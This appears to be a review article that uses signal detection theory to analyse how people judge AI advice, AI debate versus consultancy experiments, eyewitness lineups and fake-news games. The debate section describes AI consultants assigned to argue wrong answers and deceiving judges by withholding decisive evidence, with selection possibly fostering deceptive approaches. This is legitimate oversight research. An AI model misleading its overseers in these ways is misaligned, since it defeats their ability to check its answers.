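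Some responses counted as wrong advice also gave no real advice. ChatGPT 3.5 gave an "unsure" response to 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues, following the original study, classified these responses as incorrect. A participant who believed a true headline after seeing an "unsure" response therefore counted as having resisted a wrong answer.

### Doubt about the AI or confidence in oneself

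People who keep their own answer may distrust the AI or have a high opinion of their own judgement. The criterion c cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated them in an online fact-checking experiment. They found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had too little confidence in the AI. If the same holds in the ten datasets, telling people how good the AI is would address only the smaller of the two causes.

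Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers and found no systematic differences in d′ or c, even though people who do badly on their own have the most to gain from accepting advice. The tiebreaker procedure beat advice by 8 points for low performers, 3.2 for middle performers and 1.9 for high performers. These averages depend on who breaks the tie. When a low performer broke it, all three groups did 1 to 3 points worse than with advice.

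Guo and colleagues argue that the usual vocabulary hides this kind of problem. Researchers commonly call any acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance. Most of a team's errors can then count as over-reliance even when the team is less accurate than its AI alone. That lower accuracy suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often a person follows the AI with how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They then divide the lost accuracy or payoff into a part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and a part due to following it in the wrong cases. This resembles the distinction between c and d′ but does not require bell curves.

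### Explanations

Four of the datasets included conditions in which people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. These sixteen conditions added 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected d′ or c, whereas plausible explanations lowered c for the AI judges in JUPE. Dermatologists were no more accurate when they saw which features of a mole had led the AI to its diagnosis than when they saw the diagnosis alone.

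The explanations were mostly highlighted words or image regions, so the result may not apply to written arguments like those in JUPE. In three of the hotel-review conditions, people saw highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so those conditions provide little evidence about how explanations affect the use of advice.

The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate than explained advice in eleven of the sixteen conditions, including those three, and about equally accurate in two. It was less accurate in the other three, all with hotel reviews. It trailed by the most, 6 points, when people saw the AI's answer and were told how accurate the AI was. People judge these reviews barely better than chance on their own, so they have good reason to defer to an AI whose accuracy they know.

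Results in the wider literature are similarly mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI in the right cases. It classified the effect of the tested interventions as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six. It also found that researchers do not agree on how to measure appropriate reliance, so some of the conflicting results may come from differences in measurement.

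### Telling people to distrust the AI

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether telling people to be careful stops them from accepting too much wrong advice. They ran four experiments with 131 people at Paderborn University. In two of them, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they sorted images into real photographs and AI-generated fakes. Participants first did the task alone, then did it again on another day with advice supposedly from an AI. Peters and Scharlau generated the advice themselves to control its quality. Its accuracy started at 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

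All participants learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. The distrust group also read that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The distrust instruction had almost no effect on what people accepted. When the advice contradicted their answer from the first session, both groups adopted about 74% of correct advice. They adopted 34% of wrong advice with the instruction and 35% without it. Those rates give a d′ of 1.06 with the instruction and 1.04 without, and a c of about −0.13 in both groups. Because the instruction did not make people noticeably more cautious, the experiment can't show whether greater caution helps. It does suggest that a single warning at the start has little effect. Peters and Scharlau mention another experiment in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance,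 and suggest that it may have worked because it stayed visible throughout.

The d′ that Peters and Scharlau report measures how well participants told the two classes of image apart. It rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. This rise is little evidence that participants could judge the advice, because copying every answer from the AI, which was right about 80% of the time overall, would have given a d′ of about 1.66. The distrust group improved slightly less than the other group when the advice was correct. It may also have worsened slightly less when the advice was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction reduced over-reliance at most slightly and led to some under-reliance.

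Participants' ratings of trust show the same trade-off more clearly. Those who trusted the AI more gained more from its correct advice (correlation 0.38) and lost more from its wrong advice (−0.39). This would be expected if trust mainly shifts the threshold for accepting advice, as suspicion shifts the threshold in lie detection.

Participants noticed when the AI got worse, and their trust had not recovered by the end of the experiment. But their performance returned to its earlier level once the advice improved, so a trust questionnaire would have been a misleading measure of how they used the AI.

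These participants adopted correct advice more than twice as often as people in the ten datasets. One possible reason is that they saw the advice together with the image, at least a day after giving their own answer, and so were less committed to it. But the tasks and the quality of the advice also differed.

### Designs that show a recommendation

An interface's design can move a threshold without any instruction. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a given theme was present. GPT-4 had generated the AI assistance in advance, and it was right 70% of the time. One group had no assistance. Three groups saw a recommendation, which came alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

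Compared with no assistance, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19 on its own, by 0.34 with an explanation and by 0.21 with the exploration tools. The tools without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be chance. The groups did not differ significantly in d′ or in overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but were no less prone to the shift in c. People also decided faster with a recommendation, taking 29 seconds per decision when they had only the recommendation and 49 when they had only the exploration tools.

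Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and recommend designs that preserve people's own standard of evidence. However, the model's baseline for c was +1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. A recommendation with an explanation moved them closer to neutral, and whether that is harmful depends on how serious each of the two errors is.

The finding of equal sensitivity is also less firm than the shift in c. Each participant made only ten judgements in training and ten in the test, too few to measure an individual's d′ precisely, and a non-significant difference between groups does not show that their sensitivity was equal. The signal in this experiment is also whether a theme is present, rather than whether the AI's advice is correct. People with a lower c said "present" more often, but they may have done so when the AI said "absent" as well as when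 it said "present". Benk and Miller would have to calculate H and F separately for the AI's correct and incorrect recommendations to find out whether people had become more willing to accept its answers.

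## Debate and single-adviser experiments: choosing between two answers or judging one

In most of the experiments so far, judges accepted or rejected one answer at a time. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different format, debate, for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two advisers argue for rival answers to the same question, and the judge picks one. Irving and colleagues argued that debate would reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

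Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer in a set share of trials, usually half. As in debate, the judge sees both answers, so disbelieving the adviser means choosing the other one. Here H is how often the judge believes an adviser who argues for the right answer, and F is how often the judge believes one who argues for the wrong answer.

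### Three early comparisons

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested judges on hard questions about science-fiction stories. Advisers could read the story, while judges saw only the advisers' arguments and short verified quotations. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no clear difference between the two.

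*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with stronger models as advisers. Its 21 trained human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Model judges were right in 76% and 54%, respectively.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and used only models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

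### Right and wrong advisers

Judges' accuracy in consultancy differed greatly depending on whether the consultant argued for the right or the wrong answer, which the pooled scores do not show. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants argued for the right answer, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of them. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 87% when it argued for the wrong one. The d′ and c in this table are calculated from those rates and do not appear in the paper.

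| Consultant | Right advisers believed (H) | Wrong advisers believed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | +0.24 |

The judges' tendency to trust an adviser depended on who was advising them. They leaned toward believing people, much as judges do in lie-detection experiments, and toward doubting GPT-4. GPT-4 lied poorly, and judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story or about the other answer, which often exposed the lie. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, there was no lie to find, so the judges remained somewhat doubtful.

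Khan and colleagues' judges also did badly when the consultant was wrong. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get key evidence from a wrong consultant, and in 14% the judge accepted the answer of one that offered no plausible evidence. In Michael and colleagues' study, 52% of consultancy errors involved hidden evidence. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the adviser is withholding it. The judge then has little to go on except a general readiness to believe, so a trusting judge will accept wrong answers from successful liars as well as correct answers from honest advisers.

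*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says a judge may accept a false claim either because the check misses it even when done correctly or because the judge does the check incorrectly. Hidden evidence mostly causes the first kind of error, so asking judges to pay more attention would not solve the problem.

### Why more persuasive advisers lower consultancy accuracy

Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more from this selection than those arguing for the right one. The paper suggests this may be because the selection let the models explore deceptive approaches.

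A simpler explanation does not require consultants to be especially good at deception. Suppose the human judges in the table above had heard arguments that were all half a standard deviation more convincing, whether right or wrong. H would rise from 88% to 95%, and F would rise from 40% to 60%. F would rise almost three times as much because H is already close to 100%, so pooled accuracy would fall from 74% to 68%. If half the consultants are wrong, a judge who believes all of them is right exactly 50% of the time.

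In a debate, the same gain would strengthen both sides and cancel out, because a judge who finds both debaters believable still has to choose one. This would keep debate accuracy from falling but wouldn't raise it. Accuracy did rise, so the debaters must have improved more when arguing for the right answer, as Khan and colleagues' ratings of them show.

Two other results suggest that the model judges in this study were very ready to believe consultants. With more rounds of questions, right and wrong consultants both became less persuasive but accuracy went up, as happens when a judge who accepts too much becomes a little stricter. A majority vote over several judgements by the same model raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Voting removes random errors, but if a judge believes a particular consultant arguing for a wrong answer more than half the time,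 voting makes that mistake more likely.

### The share of wrong advisers

In consultancy, the judge's accuracy depends on p, the share of advisers who argue for the correct answer, just as lie-detection accuracy depends on the share of statements that are true. Using the rates from Michael and colleagues, accuracy is 0.60 + 0.28p with human consultants and 0.87 − 0.13p with GPT-4. Accuracy in debate doesn't depend on p, because every debate has one adviser arguing for the correct answer and one arguing for the incorrect answer.

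| Consultants who are right | Human consultants | GPT-4 consultants | Human debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| 75% | 81% | 77% | 84% |
| 90% | 85% | 75% | 84% |

Human consultancy would match human debate if about 86% of the consultants argued for the correct answer. Debate's ten-point advantage therefore comes partly from making half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues chose this split to represent a worst case of training on human approval, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

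Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen. That choice was correct on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without a text and 71% of those with images. They compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for its own choice and an opponent takes the other side. On the reading questions, the ranking reversed, and judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

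Judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. In open debate they followed the model's choice less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an advantage of debate, since a judge used in training should not reinforce a model's mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer debate, but it concerns how much harm each error does. When 88% of the choices are right, overall accuracy improves only if the judge catches more than seven extra percentage points of the wrong ones for each point lost on the right ones. A judge who started out very trusting could also show a small loss on right answers and a large gain on wrong ones just by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at telling them apart.

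Fixed rates would not predict open consultancy perfectly either. Judges did worse on wrong answers the consultant had chosen than on ones the experimenters had assigned, probably because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average.

More recent work has tried to make the comparison fairer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a stronger model supplies the answer and the consultant doesn't have to defend a falsehood. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) has the adviser argue each side in separate runs and scores a format by the difference in the adviser's success between the two sides. If success means that the judge believes the adviser, this difference is H − F. It doesn't depend on the share of wrong advisers but does depend on the judge's leaning, since a judge who believes every adviser scores 0.

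### Choosing is easier than judging

Even a judge with no leaning should score higher in debate than with a single adviser. Debate is what psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice, where a person chooses between two items and exactly one is the signal. Psychologists have long known that people score higher on this task than when they judge the same items one at a time.

When judging a single answer, an unbiased judge puts the threshold at d′/2, halfway between the two bell curves. A correct answer exceeds it with probability Φ(d′/2), and a wrong answer falls below it with the same probability. Accuracy is therefore

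judging one answer: Φ(d′/2)

When choosing between two, the judge picks the answer that makes the stronger impression. If the two impressions vary independently, accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve:

choosing between two: Φ(d′/√2)

At a d′ of 1, an unbiased judge is right 69% of the time when judging one answer and 76% of the time when choosing between two. The judge's ability to tell right from wrong is the same in both tasks, and the extra seven points come from having a second piece of evidence. Debate can therefore show higher raw accuracy than consultancy even if the debaters' exchange adds nothing.

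A fair comparison of the formats requires converting each score into d′ with the formula for its format. For a debate, d′ is √2 × z(accuracy). The next table uses the consultancy results to predict how accurate judges would be in debate if their d′ were the same in both formats. None of the original papers includes this calculation.

| Judges and advisers | Consultancy accuracy | d′ in consultancy | Predicted debate accuracy | Actual debate accuracy |
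|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 74% | 1.43 | 84% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers | 80% | 1.77 | 89% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 78% | 1.54 | 86% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 54% | 0.20 | 56% | 76% |

For human advisers, the prediction matches the result. About two points of the ten-point gap come from the judges' tendency to believe the adviser, and about eight come from choosing between two answers. The match is this close partly by luck, because the consultancy figures come from only 96 sessions. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges did much worse in debate than predicted, perhaps because they had less chance to question one adviser at length and expose flaws in its argument.

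The last two rows are less certain because they assume that judges had no leaning in consultancy. Any leaning would mean a higher true d′ and a higher predicted accuracy. The prediction already accounts for eight of the ten points for the human judges, but for very little for the model judges unless they were extremely credulous. If the model judges had a d′ of 1.0 in both formats, they must have believed about 99% of right consultants and 91% of wrong ones to score only 54%.

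### Two arguments from one text

The √2 in the formula assumes that the two impressions are independent. This is plausible for two unrelated tones, but debaters argue about the same question, quote from the same story and reply to each other. If ρ is the correlation between the random errors in the two impressions, accuracy becomes

Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ)))

A positive correlation between the judge's errors on the two arguments raises accuracy. If a gullible mood or a confusing story affects both arguments alike, the shared error disappears when the judge compares them. At a d′ of 1, accuracy is 84% with a ρ of 0.5, compared with 76% with a ρ of 0. A negative correlation lowers accuracy, as when a misleading passage makes the wrong answer look better and the right one correspondingly worse. Accuracy falls to 72% with a ρ of −0.5 and to 69% with a ρ of −1, the same as for judging a single answer,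 because the judge then learns nothing new from the second argument.

Either kind of correlation is plausible. The judge knows that exactly one of the two answers is right, so even in consultancy, evidence for one is evidence against the other. But the second debater can produce the passage that a lone consultant would have hidden, which gives the judge new information. The published accuracies can't settle the matter, because the match for human advisers in the table fits independent impressions but also fits a negative correlation whose harm the debaters' rebuttals happened to offset.

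For model judges, most of the benefit of debate seems to come from seeing two arguments, with little from the rebuttals. In a one-round debate where both sides write at the same time, neither can answer the other. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting their debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds. This may not hold for human judges. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped after the first round, before either side could reply.

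More text does not explain debate's advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues gave consultants twice the space per round that each debater had, and debates ended up about a third shorter than consultancies. Asking judges to choose between two answers after reading a separate consultancy for each would show how much the exchange between debaters adds.

The source of the gain may not matter to someone who only wants right answers, since debate supplies the second argument either way. But it does matter for the claim that debate makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

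### Position and the last word

A judge's general readiness to believe cannot favour either side of a debate, but other preferences can, such as one for the answer in a certain position. Khan and colleagues found this preference in model judges, most strongly in GPT-3.5-Turbo. People showed little of it when they read a debate and more when they guessed without one. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict when the experimenters swapped the two answers, and in 25% of those cases it was more than 98% confident both times. Kenton and colleagues found that position influenced model judges more in debate than in other formats.

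The usual remedy is to randomise the order or to show each debate in both orders. This keeps the preference from helping one side overall, but the judge still loses accuracy. Suppose that d′ is 1 and that the judge chooses the answer listed second unless the first looks better by at least one standard deviation. The judge will be right 92% of the time when the correct answer comes second and 50% of the time when it comes first. The average is 71%, compared with 76% for a judge with no preference. Converting that average gives a d′ of only 0.79. To recover the true value, researchers have to keep the two orders apart:

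d′ = (z(accuracy when the correct answer is first) + z(accuracy when it is second)) / √2

This correction also matters for comparing versions of debate, because a format that only weakened judges' preference for one position would raise accuracy without improving discrimination.

The evidence is mixed on whether speaking last helps an adviser. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates where the advisers wrote simultaneously and debates where one could answer the other's latest argument. Carro, Mester and others reported in 2025 that judges can favour the second speaker, and they have since used simultaneous turns. Khan and colleagues set strict word limits because longer arguments won more often with their model judge.

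### Human debate studies since 2025

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. It had 507 participants across five conditions and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, these participants could have opinions beforehand.

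With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group happened to start lower, so some of its gain may be a return toward the average. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily be chance, because the percentages imply roughly 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, giving a standard error of nearly 8 points. A second group, who read debates before discussing them with other people, improved from 52% to 63%. That increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it supports the view that debate helped.

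The consultancy score of 49% is hard to interpret. Participants who guessed would score about 50%, and so would participants who always believed the consultant, if half the consultants were wrong. Separate scores for right and wrong consultants would distinguish guessing from always believing the consultant.

The advantage that Kenton and colleagues found did not reappear for model judges. Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% of the questions right unaided, but only 79% after debate and 77% after consultancy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate. Debate could also reinforce a judge's existing beliefs, which can favour one side even though general trust cannot. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy.

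Carro and colleagues took a similar approach to Rahman and colleagues, who in 2025 also divided human and model judges by their initial beliefs. The gain from two-sided arguments in *Confirmation bias*, also from 2025, may reflect only greater doubt among judges. People have done better with debate than with consultancy, clearly so in the two story experiments and with a result in the same direction in 2026. But these gains are all in raw accuracy, and the difference between choosing one of two answers and judging a single answer could account for most of the gap in the story experiments.

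### Scoring judges claim by claim

A proposal on the forum LessWrong would apply signal detection theory to the subclaims within each debate. Before choosing a winner, judges would rate the truth of every subclaim and their confidence in that rating. Researchers could then calculate d′ over the subclaims, along with meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence distinguishes their right judgements from their wrong ones. A third AI model would flag subclaims likely to exploit human biases.

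The proposal came out of a job application and contains no data. Its author asks whether such measures would help with AI alignment or only describe how judges behave. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study still reports accuracy and confidence instead of d′ and c.

Scoring subclaims would give many more judgements per debate, but someone would have to establish whether each subclaim is true, and the judgements within a debate would not be independent. It would also miss the most common failure in the consultancy experiments, in which the adviser quotes accurately but leaves out the decisive passage. Such an adviser may make no false subclaims, so a judge could have a high d′ for subclaims and still choose the wrong answer.

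The proposal's guide to interpreting d′ also mixes the two tasks. It equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct, which is roughly right for choosing between two answers, and a d′ of 2 with about 84% correct, which is right for judging one. For choosing between two answers, a d′ of 2 would give 92% correct.

Researchers could do a simpler version of this analysis with existing data. Michael and colleagues' judges gave probabilities, and Khan and colleagues' human judges gave confidence ratings from 5% to 95%. Separating these ratings by whether the consultant was right would give a full ROC curve for consultancy. The area under the curve is the accuracy to expect when the same judges choose between two independent arguments. Researchers could compare it directly with the judges' accuracy in debate, without assuming bell curves.

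## Police lineups and fake-news games: disputes over whether judgement improved

Eyewitness researchers have long disagreed about which of two lineup formats helps witnesses more. A police lineup typically contains one suspect and five fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all six faces together and picks one or none. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one face at a time and says yes or no to each, and the first yes normally counts as the witness's choice.

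Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup in 1985. They reasoned that witnesses who see all the faces together tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit is absent. Early experiments seemed to support them, and police in Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of US jurisdictions adopted the format in some form.

In a typical experiment, participants watch a staged crime and then try to identify the culprit. Some see a lineup that includes the culprit, and others see one with an innocent suspect instead. H is the share of guilty suspects that participants identify, and F is the share for innocent suspects. Researchers usually treat picking a filler the same as picking nobody, because the police would not charge a filler.

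### Why the diagnosticity ratio rises with caution

For decades, researchers compared lineups by the diagnosticity ratio, H divided by F. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, 2012) argued that this ratio can't show which procedure is better. It illustrated the problem with average rates from a 2011 meta-analysis by Steblay, Dysart and Wells.

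| Lineup | Guilty suspects identified (H) | Innocent suspects identified (F) | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 52% | 28% | 1.86 |
| Sequential | 44% | 15% | 2.93 |

The sequential lineup cut correct identifications by 15% and false ones by 46%, which raised the ratio of correct to false identifications (H/F). That ratio can also rise because witnesses become more cautious, with no improvement in their judgement. Formats A and B from the earlier example have the same d′, yet H/F is 2 for A and 3 for the stricter B. It exceeds 5 if the same judge accepts only 32% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones.

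The ratio of H to F rises with the threshold because the threshold always lies further out in the tail of the lower bell curve than in that of the higher one. Raising the threshold therefore cuts a larger share of the lower curve's remaining area, so F shrinks proportionally faster than H. Maximising the ratio would mean telling witnesses to identify almost nobody.

Mickes and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from an earlier experiment with 1,200 simultaneous lineups, half of which contained the culprit. Counting every identification, H was 37% and F about 4%, a ratio of 9. Counting only those made with at least 90% confidence, H was 9% and F 0.2%, a ratio of 43. The witnesses, their memories and the procedure were the same in both calculations.

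The ratio is still useful to a court because an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by that factor. If half of all suspects in lineups are guilty, the rates in the table mean that 65% of suspects identified in simultaneous lineups are guilty, and 75% of those identified in sequential ones. Experienced police officers in one survey thought that at most 10% of lineups contain an innocent suspect, which would raise the figures to at least 94% and 96%. However, a stricter threshold also raises these predictive values under either procedure.

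One pair of rates per procedure can't settle the question. The ordinary formula gives a d′ of 0.63 for the simultaneous lineup and 0.89 for the sequential one, which would favour the sequential lineup. But that formula is for a person judging one face, and these witnesses had six to consider. Palmer and Brewer fitted a model of lineup decisions to earlier studies and found about the same d′ for both procedures, with a stricter threshold in sequential lineups. Mickes and colleagues called this a step forward but pointed out that the model relied on assumptions few researchers had tested, such as equally wide bell curves and the same decision rule in both formats. They recommended measuring the whole ROC curve instead.

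### Three experiments with ROC curves

Participants in their experiments watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an office, solved anagrams and then saw a single lineup. They rated their confidence from 10 to 100, so the researchers could calculate H and F at ten thresholds. Because each witness made only one identification decision that counted, the curves combine the decisions of many people.

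The first experiment tested 598 students in a laboratory, and the second repeated it online with 631 people. The third, with 556 people online, used lineups of eight that were deliberately unfair to the innocent suspect, whose picture was the culprit's photograph with a different nose, face shape, skin tone and hair colour. The simultaneous lineup had a higher curve than the sequential lineup in all three experiments. The difference was statistically significant in the first, but in the other two it was slight and could easily be chance.

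The second experiment also provides an example of how the ratio could have misled researchers.

| Identifications counted | H | F | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, any confidence | 53.0% | 9.8% | 5.4 |
| Sequential, confidence of 60 or more | 35.9% | 5.6% | 6.4 |
| Simultaneous, confidence of 70 or more | 43.2% | 5.7% | 7.6 |

Suppose witnesses in sequential lineups identified someone only when they were at least 60% confident, while those in simultaneous lineups did so at any level of confidence. A researcher who had only the first two rows would conclude that the sequential lineup was better. But police who wanted few false identifications could keep the simultaneous lineup and disregard the less confident witnesses. They would then identify 43% of guilty suspects instead of 36%, with almost the same risk to innocent ones. The two curves in this experiment did not differ significantly,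 so the seven-point advantage may not be real, but comparing H at the same F is still sound.

### The objection about three responses

A witness can identify the suspect, identify a filler or reject the whole lineup. Wells and colleagues object that ROC analysis combines the last two responses. Both suggest that the suspect is innocent, but they need not be equally strong evidence. Fillers also draw mistaken choices away from an innocent suspect. This effect, which Wells and colleagues call filler siphoning, can make a lineup safer even if witnesses remember the culprit no better.

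Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, reply that the diagnosticity ratio combines the same two responses, so this can't be a reason to prefer it. They also argue that the police need to distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones, and that counting fillers as false alarms measures something else. In data that Wells and colleagues had analysed, fair lineups did better than biased ones when only innocent suspects counted as false alarms. When fillers counted too, biased lineups did better, because some of their fillers looked nothing like the culprit and were easy to rule out.

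Wells and colleagues prefer to calculate how much each response changes the probability of guilt. Rotello and Chen show that this measure also depends on both discrimination and caution. An identification from witnesses with a d′ of 1.0 can be more informative than one from witnesses with a d′ of 1.5, if the first group is cautious enough.

But the objection has some merit, because a procedure's ROC curve depends on its rules as well as on the witness's memory. Rotello and Chen simulated witnesses with a d′ of 1.5 who chose the first face in a sequential lineup that looked familiar enough. Under their assumptions, a witness whose threshold is one standard deviation above the average filler identifies 47% of guilty suspects (H) and 11% of innocent ones (F). Lowering the threshold to the level of the average filler raises F to 16%, as expected, but reduces H to 31%, because the witness often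 picks a filler before reaching the culprit. A witness who accepts anybody always picks the first face, which is the culprit's one time in six.

The stopping rule therefore lowers the sequential curve, even though the simulated witnesses' memories are as good as before. When the witnesses could see all the faces and switch to a stronger match, the curve looked just like the simultaneous one.

An ROC curve directly shows which procedure gives police more correct identifications for a given rate of false ones. A separate question is in which procedure witnesses are better at telling the culprit from other people. To answer it, researchers in 2020 built a model of each procedure, including the stopping rule for sequential lineups. They fitted the models to 22 older studies, a new experiment with 589 people, and eight later studies, for a total of 10,913 participants.

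Underlying discrimination did not differ significantly between simultaneous and sequential lineups in the older studies, the new experiment or the later studies. The later studies included the one experiment in which Mickes and colleagues had found a significantly higher ROC curve for simultaneous lineups. Across all the data, the distance between the bell curves was greater for simultaneous lineups by an average of 0.09, but the median difference was only 0.03. Witnesses were more cautious with sequential lineups in the older studies and the new experiment, though not in the later studies. The supposed superiority of sequential lineups therefore probably came mostly from witnesses' caution, and the evidence that simultaneous lineups improve discrimination is also weak.

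### Applying the lineup results to AI answers

If a larger share of accepted answers is correct under a new format, judges may likewise only be applying a stricter threshold. When judges rate their confidence, a developer can check this by raising the confidence cut-off under the old format until both formats let through the same share of wrong answers, then comparing how many correct answers each accepts.

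The problem of three responses also arises when judges can answer "unsure". Wen and colleagues counted these ratings as disapproval, which lowers both H and F. If an explanation leaves judges undecided about answers they would otherwise have approved, this method makes them appear stricter. Counting "unsure" as approval would hide the change. Reporting the shares of approval, disapproval and "unsure" separately for correct and wrong answers avoids the choice.

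The stopping rule matters when a user asks an AI model for several answers. A user who reads them in turn and takes the first that seems good enough is like a witness in a sequential lineup. A user who compares them all before choosing may choose more correct answers without being any better at recognising a correct answer. An experiment comparing these two formats would need a signal detection model of each, like those used in the lineup research.

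Checking AI answers is usually simpler than a lineup, however. A judge who sees one answer has no fillers to choose by mistake, so F can range from 0 to 100% and the ordinary formula for d′ applies. A judge can also assess dozens of answers, whereas an eyewitness usually makes one identification, so researchers can draw an ROC curve for each judge without combining people who have different thresholds.

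### Games that teach people to spot false news

The second dispute is about training the judge rather than changing the format. In *Bad News*, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes, the player plays someone who spreads false news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The player uses six techniques, such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. The game is based on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weak form of a misleading argument makes people more resistant to stronger ones. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19.

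In the experiments, people rated news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. The games lowered their ratings of false items, and the researchers concluded that players had become better at spotting misinformation. But a game that made people distrust all news would also lower those ratings. In one 2020 experiment, participants rated 18 false tweets and 3 true ones, and the published analysis left out the true ones.

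Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on these games with ROC curves. A true item is the signal and "true" is the yes response, which matches the convention for AI answers. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve and bias by B″D, which runs from −1 to 1 and, like c, is positive when people lean toward "false".

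| Game and experiment | Participants | Area before → after | Bias before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, 21 tweets | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, item set A | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, item set B | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
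| *Bad News*, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |

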